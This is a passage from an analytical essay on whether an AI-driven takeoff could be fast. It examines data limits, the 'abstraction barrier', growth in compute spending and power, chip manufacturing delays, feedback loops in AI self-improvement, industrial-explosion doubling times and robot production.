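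The figure of 300 years also has a weakness, because if people record their work for four months, the recordings contain no complete plan that took longer than that. An AI could learn from them how a manager runs a meeting, but not whether the manager's strategy pays off in five years. Historical records would help. Human managers don't see many five-year strategies through either, so an AI only has to learn more from that scarce evidence than they do.

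Reed's objection is weakest for AI research. A laboratory already has its own code and experimental results, and it could record its staff without asking another company. If it employed 3,000 researchers, four months of recordings would contain 1,000 years of experience. Reed accepts that programming is an exception to his argument, but he thinks much of the rest of AI research depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. A lack of data therefore seems more likely to limit how widely AI's abilities spread than to stop AI from speeding up AI research.

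### The abstraction barrier

AI might also be limited by human data in a way that more human data would not fix. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, proposed one of the bottlenecks it lists, the "abstraction barrier". Models learn concepts such as force and causality from human writing, but may be unable to use raw observations to form concepts as new as those once were. An AI could then think faster and remember more than any person but still be limited to ideas people already have.

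Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model with only pre-Newtonian knowledge could reach general relativity, even with as much text as a modern model has, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. This is a very demanding test, since people took more than two centuries to get from Newton's laws to general relativity and made many new observations along the way. Failure would show only that a model could not do the same from old books. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested the fairer test of whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

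Researchers have begun to build models for such tests. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion pieces of English text from before 1931. After seeing a few examples of Python, a modern programming language, the model could write very simple programs. When given a function that encoded a message, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All of its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples.

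The model's limits may be due as much to its training as to difficulty with abstraction. Machine transcriptions of old books contain many errors, and Levine and colleagues found that a model learned from uncorrected ones only 30 per cent as efficiently as from human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70 per cent. The training data also accidentally included some later text, so the model had information about the United Nations.

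The largest models of this kind are far smaller than the best current ones. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still counted talkie among the largest in September. It also warns that telling a modern model to ignore later discoveries does not reliably work. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model trained on text from before 1900 and then rewarded for reasoning about observations that the physics of the time could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect. The model's task is easier than making the original discovery, because somebody who knows the answer has picked out the important observations.

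AI's mathematical results in 2026 are better evidence of what the strongest models can do. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an outside force, can produce infinite values in a finite time. They also mention a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. No human text contained these proofs, so AI can discover things that people did not know.

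However, people had chosen both problems and defined the concepts needed to state them. A proof can involve an original construction without introducing a concept as new as Newton's idea of force, and finding a proof does not require observing the physical world. The results therefore show that AI can go beyond existing human knowledge, but not whether it can derive new physical concepts from raw data.

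Self-improving AI may not need to invent new concepts. The Transformer, one of the most valuable discoveries in recent AI research, largely combined parts that researchers already had. If more discoveries of this kind are enough, difficulty inventing concepts would do little to slow software research. It could still slow physics, where new concepts have to be tested by experiment.

### Narrow and broad gains

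The new mathematics also came from a field where computers can check the answers. The program Lean, for example, can verify every step of a proof written in its formal language. Other work gives an AI much slower or less reliable feedback:

| Work | What shows whether it succeeded | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A program checks the proof | Seconds to hours |
| Making code faster | Automatic tests and a timer | Seconds to hours |
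| Finding a better way to train AI | Training runs with and without the change | Hours to months |
| Running a company | Sales, costs and what rivals do | Months to years |
| Slowing human ageing | The health of people who take the treatment | Decades |

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad ability, which is useful in the wider economy. If E is the percentage by which a 1 per cent rise in efficiency speeds up algorithmic improvement, efficiency accelerates when E is above 1, but broad ability accelerates only if

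E + s > 1

Here s describes how the effect of efficiency on broad ability changes as efficiency rises. If s is −0.2, each 1 per cent rise in efficiency makes further gains about 0.2 per cent less useful for broad ability. This could happen if the remaining tasks needed data that better algorithms could not provide.

With E at 1.1 and s at −0.2, the sum is 0.9, so efficiency accelerates while growth in broad ability slows. By the time efficiency has risen 100-fold, it is growing about 1.6 times as fast as at the start, and broad ability about 0.6 times as fast. A laboratory that tested its AI mainly on mathematics and programming could easily mistake this for an explosion in general intelligence.

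To test how far such gains would spread, Davidson suggests developing a learning method on mathematics and programming, then trying it on unfamiliar accounting software, a complicated video game or a government computer system. If the method worked well on all of them, it would probably work in many ordinary jobs too. If it failed, AI would probably have to learn each job through practice in the real world, as Reed expects.

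## Capital and energy

If better software and data were not enough to keep AI improving, laboratories would need more and more chips, the money to buy them and the electricity to run them. All three have grown very quickly in recent years. That growth can't continue for long, but it could easily outlast a fast takeoff.

### Current spending, capacity and power

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the world's AI hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their capital spending, which they expect to reach $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Some of this spending is not for AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only about $51 billion of the company's $79 billion. But the total leaves out every other company, and Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close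 to $1 trillion a year.

The world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3 times a year from 2022, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's work from January. Growth has probably slowed since then. In a newer Epoch AI estimate, the capacity that companies add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5 times a year from 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will also fall towards 2.5 times a year.

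The Decoder reports Epoch AI's January estimate that all these chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice as much as New York City uses. Demand for power grows more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more computing per watt. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. The record for data-centre power doubles every 10 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, or grows about 2.3 times a year. Computing per watt therefore improves by roughly 40 per cent a year.

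### Running out of GDP

Spending that grows much faster than the economy soon takes up a large share of it. Suppose AI spending starts at $730 billion in 2026 and world output stays at about $120 trillion a year. The table shows what happens if spending grows 2.5 times a year, which is Genewein and colleagues' figure for past investment, or 1.84 times a year, as in the latest quarter:

| Year | Spending at 2.5 times a year | Share of world output | Spending at 1.84 times a year | Share of world output |
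|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2027 | $1.8 trillion | 1.5% | $1.3 trillion | 1.1% |
| 2028 | $4.6 trillion | 3.8% | $2.5 trillion | 2.1% |
| 2029 | $11 trillion | 9.5% | $4.5 trillion | 3.8% |
| 2030 | $29 trillion | 24% | $8.4 trillion | 7.0% |
| 2031 | $71 trillion | 59% | $15 trillion | 13% |
| 2032 | $178 trillion | 149% | $28 trillion | 24% |

At the faster rate, spending would pass 1 per cent of world output in 2027, 10 per cent around the start of 2030 and 100 per cent in 2032. Ordinary economic growth of 3 per cent a year would not change these dates much. The practical limit is well below 100 per cent, because people also need food, housing and other goods.

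This is the "running out of GDP" argument. Growth in spending has supplied much of the growth in computing power, but spending growth has to slow within several years. It may already be slowing. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, only 37 per cent more than in 2026. Slower spending growth postpones the ceiling, but computing power also grows more slowly in the meantime.

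Once AI's share of world output stopped rising, spending on AI could grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy grew 3 per cent a year and chips gave 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, computing power would multiply by about 1.55 a year, compared with 3.75 under the trends that Genewein and colleagues describe. A tenfold increase would take more than five years instead of less than two.

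Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much this would slow AI itself. In their model, the time horizon depends on the effective compute that goes into training, and algorithms improve through experiments. They use Jones's equation, but with experimental compute in place of researchers. If computing power for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, the model eventually gives

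growth in time horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth in computing power

where e is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. Growth here means the logarithmic growth rate. If e and λ/β stay constant, halving the growth in computing power halves the growth in the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate e at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, computing power that grew 3.75-fold a year would double the time horizon about every 7 months, which matches the record from 2019 to 2025. If computing power grew 1.55-fold a year, each doubling would take about 22 months.

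Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its computing costs, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, four years later than if computing power had kept to its earlier trend. The delay for an 80 per cent success rate is longer, at seven years, because AI reaches that standard later and more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period.

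As a check, they compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms but were trained with different amounts of computation. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with computation in a roughly straight line, as the model predicts, though the line flattened slightly at the top. If that flattening is real, slower growth in computing power would delay AI that can do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

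The forecast assumes that only experimental compute improves algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues show that including human researchers makes little difference, since halving the growth in computing power would still cut growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent. But they explicitly assume that there will be no software intelligence explosion. Their result therefore shows how serious a chip shortage would be if thinking could not make up for it, but it is not evidence that thinking could not do so.

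Recent data also fit the model rather poorly. Additions to computing capacity have grown more slowly since 2023, but by Tadepalli's figures the time horizon has since doubled about every 131 days, faster than the earlier seven-month trend. Laboratories may have obtained a larger share of the world's chips or found better uses for them. Either way, progress does not seem to follow the growth of computing power as closely as the formula implies. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR predicts a milder effect, with limits on computing slowing the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms partly making up for this.

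### AI that pays for its own chips

A capable AI earns money that its owner can spend on more chips, whereas the argument about GDP treats AI only as a cost. This already happens to some extent. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew 48 per cent, and the company's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply.

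So far the income does not cover the spending. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell by 70 per cent in a year to $62 billion. Amazon's went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13 per cent in a day after it published its results, although slower growth in its search business was also a reason.

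Companies can borrow money or sell shares to keep building, as long as investors believe AI will earn much more later. If investors lost that confidence, growth in computing power could slow long before AI took up a large share of world output. Human-level AI would probably make investors more willing to fund that growth, because they would no longer have to guess whether AI could do most office work.

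*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with technological loops between research fields. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips would let software researchers run more experiments. Higher output pays for more research in both fields. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, even if none is strong enough alone.

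In a simplified example with two loops, AI labour equals the efficiency of the software multiplied by the number of chips.

- **Software:** each doubling of AI labour leads to 0.8 of a doubling in software efficiency. Without other loops, one initial doubling leads to 0.8 of another, then 0.64, and so on, which adds up to five doublings in total.
- **Income:** each doubling of AI labour earns enough to buy 0.4 of a doubling in chips. Without other loops, this effect fades even sooner, after a total of about 1.7 doublings.

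With both loops running, each doubling of AI labour leads to 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 further doublings, so growth accelerates. 0.8 is also Tadepalli's estimate of the returns to efficiency research when experimental compute counts as an input. If that estimate is right, an income loop just above 0.2 would be enough to make growth accelerate.

Davidson and colleagues use a simple simulation that matches recent trends in AI progress. If AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors, simulated growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

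A company needs time to sell its AI's services, order chips and build somewhere to put them, so the income loop works much more slowly than the software loop. In the two-loop example, better software might arrive within weeks, but the extra chips only after a year or two. Until then, the laboratory would have only the weaker software loop, and progress would slow down. Income from AI therefore makes an eventual acceleration more likely, but it raises the chance of a takeoff in under a year by much less. We also cannot infer how long a takeoff would last from the six years in the simulation, because AI could become superintelligent well before growth in the model reaches infinity.

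### How fast the whole economy could grow

The ceiling on AI spending would also rise if AI made the economy grow much faster. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider whether this could happen if AI could replace human workers in most or all tasks. They call growth explosive if world output in a year is at least 30 per cent above its previous peak.

Their simplest model has no new technology at all. People save part of their income and invest it in ordinary equipment and in machines that run AI workers, which then produce more income. Growth in this model is proportional to

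share of income saved / (cost of one AI worker)^0.7

Erdil and Besiroglu assume that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would have cost about $15,000 in hardware. At that price, output grows by 30 per cent a year if people save about 20 per cent of their income, a normal rate for Western countries. Long delays in investment reduce growth only slightly.

The growth rate is quite sensitive to the cost of an AI worker. If matching a brain took 10¹⁶ operations a second, as the forum post on Yudkowsky's argument estimated, the hardware would have cost $150,000 and growth would have been about 6 per cent. Three more years of hardware improvement at 1.5 times a year would reduce the cost to about $44,000 and raise growth to about 14 per cent, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but less than half the explosive rate.

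New technology makes explosive growth more likely. In a second model, each doubling of capital, which now includes AI workers, raises output by β doublings. The extra output also pays for research, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite evidence that each doubling of research investment eventually raises productivity by about 0.32 of a doubling. Growth accelerates if β + 0.32 exceeds 1, so β must be above 0.68. If twice as many factories and AI workers produce twice as much, β is 1 and the condition easily holds.

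Erdil and Besiroglu then assess nine objections and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth. They take regulation seriously, but think that to prevent such growth, governments would generally have to coordinate worldwide for a long time, despite strong incentives to use AI and the falling cost of training it. They are less convinced that land, energy or physical limits would soon hold back the economy, because people who make this argument rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. They also doubt that a preference for goods made by people would prevent explosive growth if AI could replace workers across a wide range of tasks. They think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century, but warn against confidence because the models go far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them.

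Their demand for numbers is fair, although one uncertain number can greatly affect the results of their own model. It matters more for the length of a takeoff that even explosive growth takes time. An economy growing by 30 per cent a year needs about 2.6 years to double. That growth would help pay for chips in a five-year takeoff, but it would hardly increase the most that could be spent in a one-year takeoff.

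### Getting power within a year

American companies must wait years for new power because the ageing grid is struggling to meet demand, according to Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. A nuclear power station usually takes more than five years to build. A large gas-fired one takes at least two, and longer if the turbine manufacturer has a backlog. Connecting a large site to the grid can also take several years, particularly if it needs new transmission lines. Smaller gas turbines, engines, or solar panels with batteries can supply a data centre on site within months, if the company can get the equipment and permits. If takeoff lasted a year, only these on-site projects could start after human-level AI arrived and still make much difference.

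Companies can afford to pay extra to get power quickly because electricity costs far less than chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Chinese data centre with 170 megawatts of computing equipment cost $6.4 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt of electricity costs about $0.5 billion a year, or $3 billion over the six years that Google's servers usually last. If on-site generators tripled the price of electricity, they would add about $6 billion, or 15 per cent, to the total cost. Leaving the chips idle for a year would probably cost more. A shortage of turbines, slow permits or local opposition is therefore more likely to delay a project than the price of power.

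Projects already under way when human-level AI arrived would also continue to add capacity. The buildings at the Chinese site took about two years on average to go from the start of work on the shell to nearly full operation. At that pace, much of the capacity that opened during a one-year takeoff would come from decisions made before the takeoff began. If recent trends held, the world's AI computing capacity would grow by about 2.5 to 3.3 times in that year. The calculations of a software intelligence explosion leave out this growth. But human-level AI could not make these projects finish much sooner unless it found ways to speed up construction.

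Power becomes a more serious limit if takeoff lasts several years. The world generates roughly 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. If AI's demand started at 10 gigawatts in January 2026 and grew 2.3 times a year, it would reach 1 per cent of that in mid-2027, 10 per cent in early 2030 and all of it in early 2033. If AI spending grew 2.5 times a year, it would reach the same shares of world output at almost the same times. New power stations would raise the limit, but total generation has never grown nearly as fast as AI's demand does in this example.

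### Horinger and Colossus 2

China has plenty of electricity but too few good chips, the opposite of the United States' problem. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap in AI. One of its examples is a floating platform 70 kilometres off the southern coast, with two wind turbines as tall as a 73-storey building.

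Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examine how far abundant power has helped at one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei built in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They conclude that the site runs about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100s (90 per cent interval: 36,000 to 141,000).

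The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity as Horinger. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. The weakness of Huawei's chips explains only part of the difference. Most of the chips at Horinger do about 0.76 times as much computing as an H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 do about 2.5 times as much. If every chip at Horinger were replaced with a B200 or B300, the site's capacity would rise about 3.5 times, but Colossus 2 would still have four times as much.

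Cheap electricity can partly make up for weaker chips. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* compares a Huawei system of 384 chips with an Nvidia system of 72. Huawei's system does about 1.7 times as much computing, but it uses 559 kilowatts to Nvidia's 145, or about 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of computing. A country with spare power can accept this waste. But this approach also needs many more chips, and Huawei can't make enough of them.

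According to Epoch AI, Huawei's main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI expects Chinese production to narrow the gap to 11 times by 2028, but Nvidia will by then get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte as Huawei. Huawei's total computing output would then be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

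Horinger should grow to the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s by early 2028, and Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least then. If a Chinese laboratory reached human-level AI under these conditions, it would depend more on better software than an American rival would, and extra power stations would do little to speed up its progress.

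## Materials, factories and robots

Huawei can get enough electricity to run far more AI chips than it can make. Making chips is physical work, and an AI without robots can do only part of it. The AI can write software, design a chip, operate existing computer-controlled machines, and tell people what to do. It then has to wait for factories to make the chips, and perhaps for people to build the factories first.

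### From a design to a working chip

If a human-level AI designs a better AI chip for a manufacturing process that a factory already runs, production can often start without delay, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). A new process takes longer. C. C. Wei runs TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter* reports his estimate that customers need two to three years to learn to design a complex chip for a new process, and another one or two to test it and raise production. AI would probably save the most time on design, because that work is done on computers.

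The designer then has to wait for factory capacity. Customers commit to their orders about six months before production starts, and making and packaging the chips takes another four to six months, according to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*. Paying a large premium sometimes gets an order through sooner. But S&P Global (2026) reports that TSMC's factories were running at 96.6 per cent of capacity, so speeding up one customer's order mostly delays other customers' orders.

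Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip's processor, or logic die, leaves the factory about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. About eight weeks after the die leaves, another plant joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a step called advanced packaging. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic dies. With enough memory and packaging, they could in principle have made about eight times as many chips by diverting dies from phones and other products.

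Packaging capacity can grow quickly. According to Epoch AI, it grew from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Demand has grown even faster, and Wei told investors on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth.

Production of logic dies is harder to expand. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by 5 to 10 per cent a year, according to the Korean news report *TSMC: "No sign at all of slowing chip demand"* (Park, 2026). SemiWiki quotes Wei as saying that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. The factory also needs machines that print tiny patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and they can cost $300 million each, according to RTÉ. The Next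 Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that delivery takes more than a year and that ASML has sold nearly all of its output for 2027. ASML plans to make about 65 of its standard model in 2026 and to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027.

Developing a new chipmaking process and building the factories to run it takes five to seven years. TSMC's next process, A14, should reach volume production in 2028. It fits nearly 20 per cent more circuitry into the same area than the current process and runs 10 to 15 per cent faster at the same power. Together, these gains would give about a third more computing per chip, even with no improvement in chip design.

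The finished chips then go into a data centre with power and cooling. This adds little time if one is ready, but otherwise the wait could be about two years, as at Horinger. TSMC checks on its customers' building sites to make sure its chips will not sit in storage.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought divides the ways AI could improve AI into three loops. Its figures, which it calls very rough, are these:

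| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and chip-making machines | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, using robots | Years to build each factory | 80% | 10⁵ times, using energy on Earth |

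The software loop needs no new factories, because a laboratory can run better software on the chips it has. The chip technology loop partly needs them. An existing factory can make chips with a new design, but a better EUV machine is useless until ASML builds it and a chipmaker installs it. The chip production loop needs new factories in every round, because its output is more factories.

Forethought expects AI to take over the three kinds of work in that order, and the earlier loops to keep running when the later ones begin. This gives three types of intelligence explosion. A software explosion uses only the first loop, an "AI-technology" explosion uses the first two, and a "full-stack" explosion uses all three. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war, Forethought puts the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50 per cent with the first loop alone, 75 per cent with the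 first two and 90 per cent with all three.

Acceleration becomes more likely with each loop, partly because diminishing returns are weaker in manufacturing than in research. Twice as many robots can build about twice as many new ones, but doubling the number of researchers may not double their discoveries. Returns to chip research have also been high, with each doubling of the inputs to hardware research leading to about five doublings in computing per dollar. Those inputs included equipment as well as people, so doubling the thinking alone would lead to fewer.

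However, the explosions most likely to accelerate also start the most slowly. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing capacity, and its factories add 150 units a year. An AI spends three months designing a chip that gets twice as much computing from each wafer, and every factory immediately switches to it. The new chips take six months to make, so they arrive after nine months. At the end of the first year the world has 287.5 units, only 15 per cent more than the 250 it would have had with the old chips. After two years it has 47 per cent more. This example ignores the queue, the shortage of memory and the time needed to test the design, so the real gain in the first year would be smaller.

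Forethought's "many months" also looks optimistic for anything beyond a new design, compared with TSMC's five to seven years. Those years include research that AI could speed up, but also construction and the work of raising production. Forethought thinks AI might shorten these delays too. In its "rapid" scenario, software first becomes at least a million times more efficient, and the resulting AI finds much faster ways to build factories. In the "bumpy" scenario, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, so further rapid progress has to wait for the other loops. In the "gradual" scenario, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only once all three loops are running.

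### Doubling times

Robots and factories that could build more robots and factories would multiply like a population. Researchers call this an industrial explosion and measure its speed by the doubling time, which is how long output takes to double.

The doubling time depends on what a machine produces, what it costs and how long it lasts. Suppose a machine costs $100,000, lasts ten years, and makes $80,000 worth of new machines a year after paying for energy and materials. If about a tenth of the machines wear out each year, their number grows at a rate of

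80,000 / 100,000 − 1/10 = 0.7 a year

and the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.7, or about one year. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Machines last five years instead of ten | 1.2 years |
| Each new machine takes six months to start work | 1.3 years |
| Machines cost twice as much | 2.3 years |
| Half of the output goes to consumers | 2.3 years |

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot working day and night in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. The number of robots still could not double every few weeks, because the cost of adding a robot has to include everything it depends on, including a factory to work in and the steel, machine tools and power the factory needs.

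Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using the US government's tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. If machines did all the work with 2017 production methods, physical output could double roughly every year. Doubling would take 20 months if the owners reinvested only half of that output, and closer to two years if they gave up fossil fuels. Growth would change little even if robots and chips were ten times as expensive, because they are a small part of what such an economy builds.

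Today's economy could not grow that fast straight away, since it makes plenty of consumer goods but few machine tools and hardly any robots. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* models the change industry by industry while keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. It tracks energy output, because everything needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build. If factories run around the clock, new equipment takes half a year to start working, and half of output goes into investment, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3.

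Chip factories fit this model badly. Its main results allow for delays of up to a year, but a chip factory needs three to five years to reach full production. If the economy doubled every year and a factory took four years, builders would have to plan for 16 times the capacity the economy needed at the start of construction. Chips are a small share of all physical capital, so a booming economy might afford this, but builders would also have to order the EUV machines years ahead.

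The doubling time could eventually fall well below a year. Forethought points out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and that each new fly has a brain, which is a kind of computer. This is weak evidence about chips, because a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software, but it does suggest that physics allows much faster copying than industry has achieved. None of these estimates supports a takeoff that relies on industrial growth and takes less than a year, because the first doubling from today's economy takes several years.

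### Robots in 2026

Manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Most could do little useful work, and buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing. Production had been doubling every six months, but from such a small base that the trend is a poor guide to future growth. Factories also installed about 570,000 robotic arms, a much older product whose output takes around eight years to double.

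Binder thinks poor control has held robots back more than poor hardware has. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they could not see, so engineers had to program every motion. Meanwhile, people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material, build underwater and perform surgery. AI is starting to replace the person at the controls, and current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Binder expects an AI that can do every remote job to be able to operate a robot too. That is plausible for an AI that is human-level at everything, but an AI could become an excellent AI researcher while still being bad at controlling robots.

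Even very capable robots would be scarce for years. Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become useful at the end of 2027, with ordinary people managing the expansion. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precise gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid uses six of one important type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, so current supply would limit output to 500,000 humanoids a year even if humanoid makers bought them all.

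Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think supply could grow 10 to 30 times under such demand. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. If 10 million robots worked around the clock, they would work as many hours as about 44 million full-time workers, a small fraction of the billions of people who do physical work.

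### Ore, customers and repairs

Growth uses up the best raw materials first. Copper ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent now, so miners must process four times as much rock for each tonne of metal. Binder replies that mining is only about 1 per cent of output. If mining costs tripled, the economy would spend about 3 per cent of output on it, which would slow growth only slightly. The only real shortage he expects is of oil, once the economy has grown severalfold.

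This addresses concerns about cost better than concerns about time. Reducers are a tiny part of the world economy, but a shortage of them would delay every humanoid factory. A mine that took years to open could cause a similar delay, even if its output cost little.

Another objection is that consumers would not want so many goods. In the early years, though, most customers would be other producers, with robot makers buying steel and steelmakers buying robots. Binder adds that giving everybody the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. He also expects countries and companies to keep investing to avoid falling behind their rivals.

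That last point is a prediction about politics, which the industry tables cannot support. The online forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, objected that Binder's analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. This seems right, because the doubling times show how fast an automated economy could grow if its owners tried to make it grow.

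Maintenance slows growth but does not easily stop it. In the earlier example, a machine would fail to replace itself only if it wore out within 15 months. The harder problem is that repairs are varied and fiddly, so robots may learn to do them late. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in every 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Those workers would need training, and many would have to move.

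### People as the AI's hands

Before robots were available, an AI could direct human workers through an earpiece, watching through a camera and correcting mistakes as they happened. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect this to be the first stage of rapid industrial growth, and argue that AI-directed human labour could increase physical output tenfold within a few years.

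Direction from AI would help most where skill or organisation is scarce. A novice following an expert AI's instructions through an earpiece could wire a data centre, repair a pump or prepare laboratory samples. Better management could also save a lot of time. Tesla's factory in Shanghai produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began, while similar projects outside China typically take at least two years. Some of that difference comes from permits and suppliers, but some comes from planning, which an AI could improve.

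ASML has found savings of this kind without AI or robots. It is cutting the time to build and test an EUV machine from 22 weeks to 15 or 16, partly by testing less and converting research space to production. The same space could then produce about 40 per cent more machines. But having less room for research might delay the next generation of machines, and customers would still wait for parts from ASML's suppliers.

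Adding workers would help less, because labour is often not the scarce input. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories for 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 staff. Any large country could find that many people, but the factories would still need reducers, and concrete would still need time to harden. An AI that directed people well could bring the first robot factories and data centres forward by months, but chips would still spend most of their months in production going through machines that already run day and night.

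### Experiments that take their own time

Some research is slow because the process being studied is slow. A chemist who wants to know whether a plastic will last ten years at 20 °C can speed up the test by heating it. As a rough rule, each extra 10 °C doubles the rate of a reaction, so at 70 °C the plastic ages 32 times as fast and the test takes about four months. But the heat may also start reactions that would never happen at room temperature, and then the quick test gives the wrong result. An AI could choose the temperature better or simulate the reaction, but it would still need some slow tests to check whether its shortcuts worked.

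Clinical trials have a similar limit, even before a regulator looks at the results. Suppose researchers need to observe 200 deaths to tell whether a drug for a serious disease works, and 10 per cent of patients die each year. The trial takes about two years with 1,000 patients and about ten weeks with 10,000. Money and good organisation can therefore greatly shorten some trials, but only if the drug acts quickly. If it prevents deaths only after five years of treatment, or causes cancer after ten, a one-year trial would not show this even with a million patients. Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign instead, such as the size of a tumour, but only after long studies have shown that the sign predicts survival.

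Chip manufacturing research requires physical experiments, unlike AI research done on computers. Engineers who change one step of a process can often check that step within days. To learn how the change affects a finished chip, they have to send wafers through all the remaining steps. If that takes three months, they can learn from only four rounds of results a year.

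## Regulation and public acceptance

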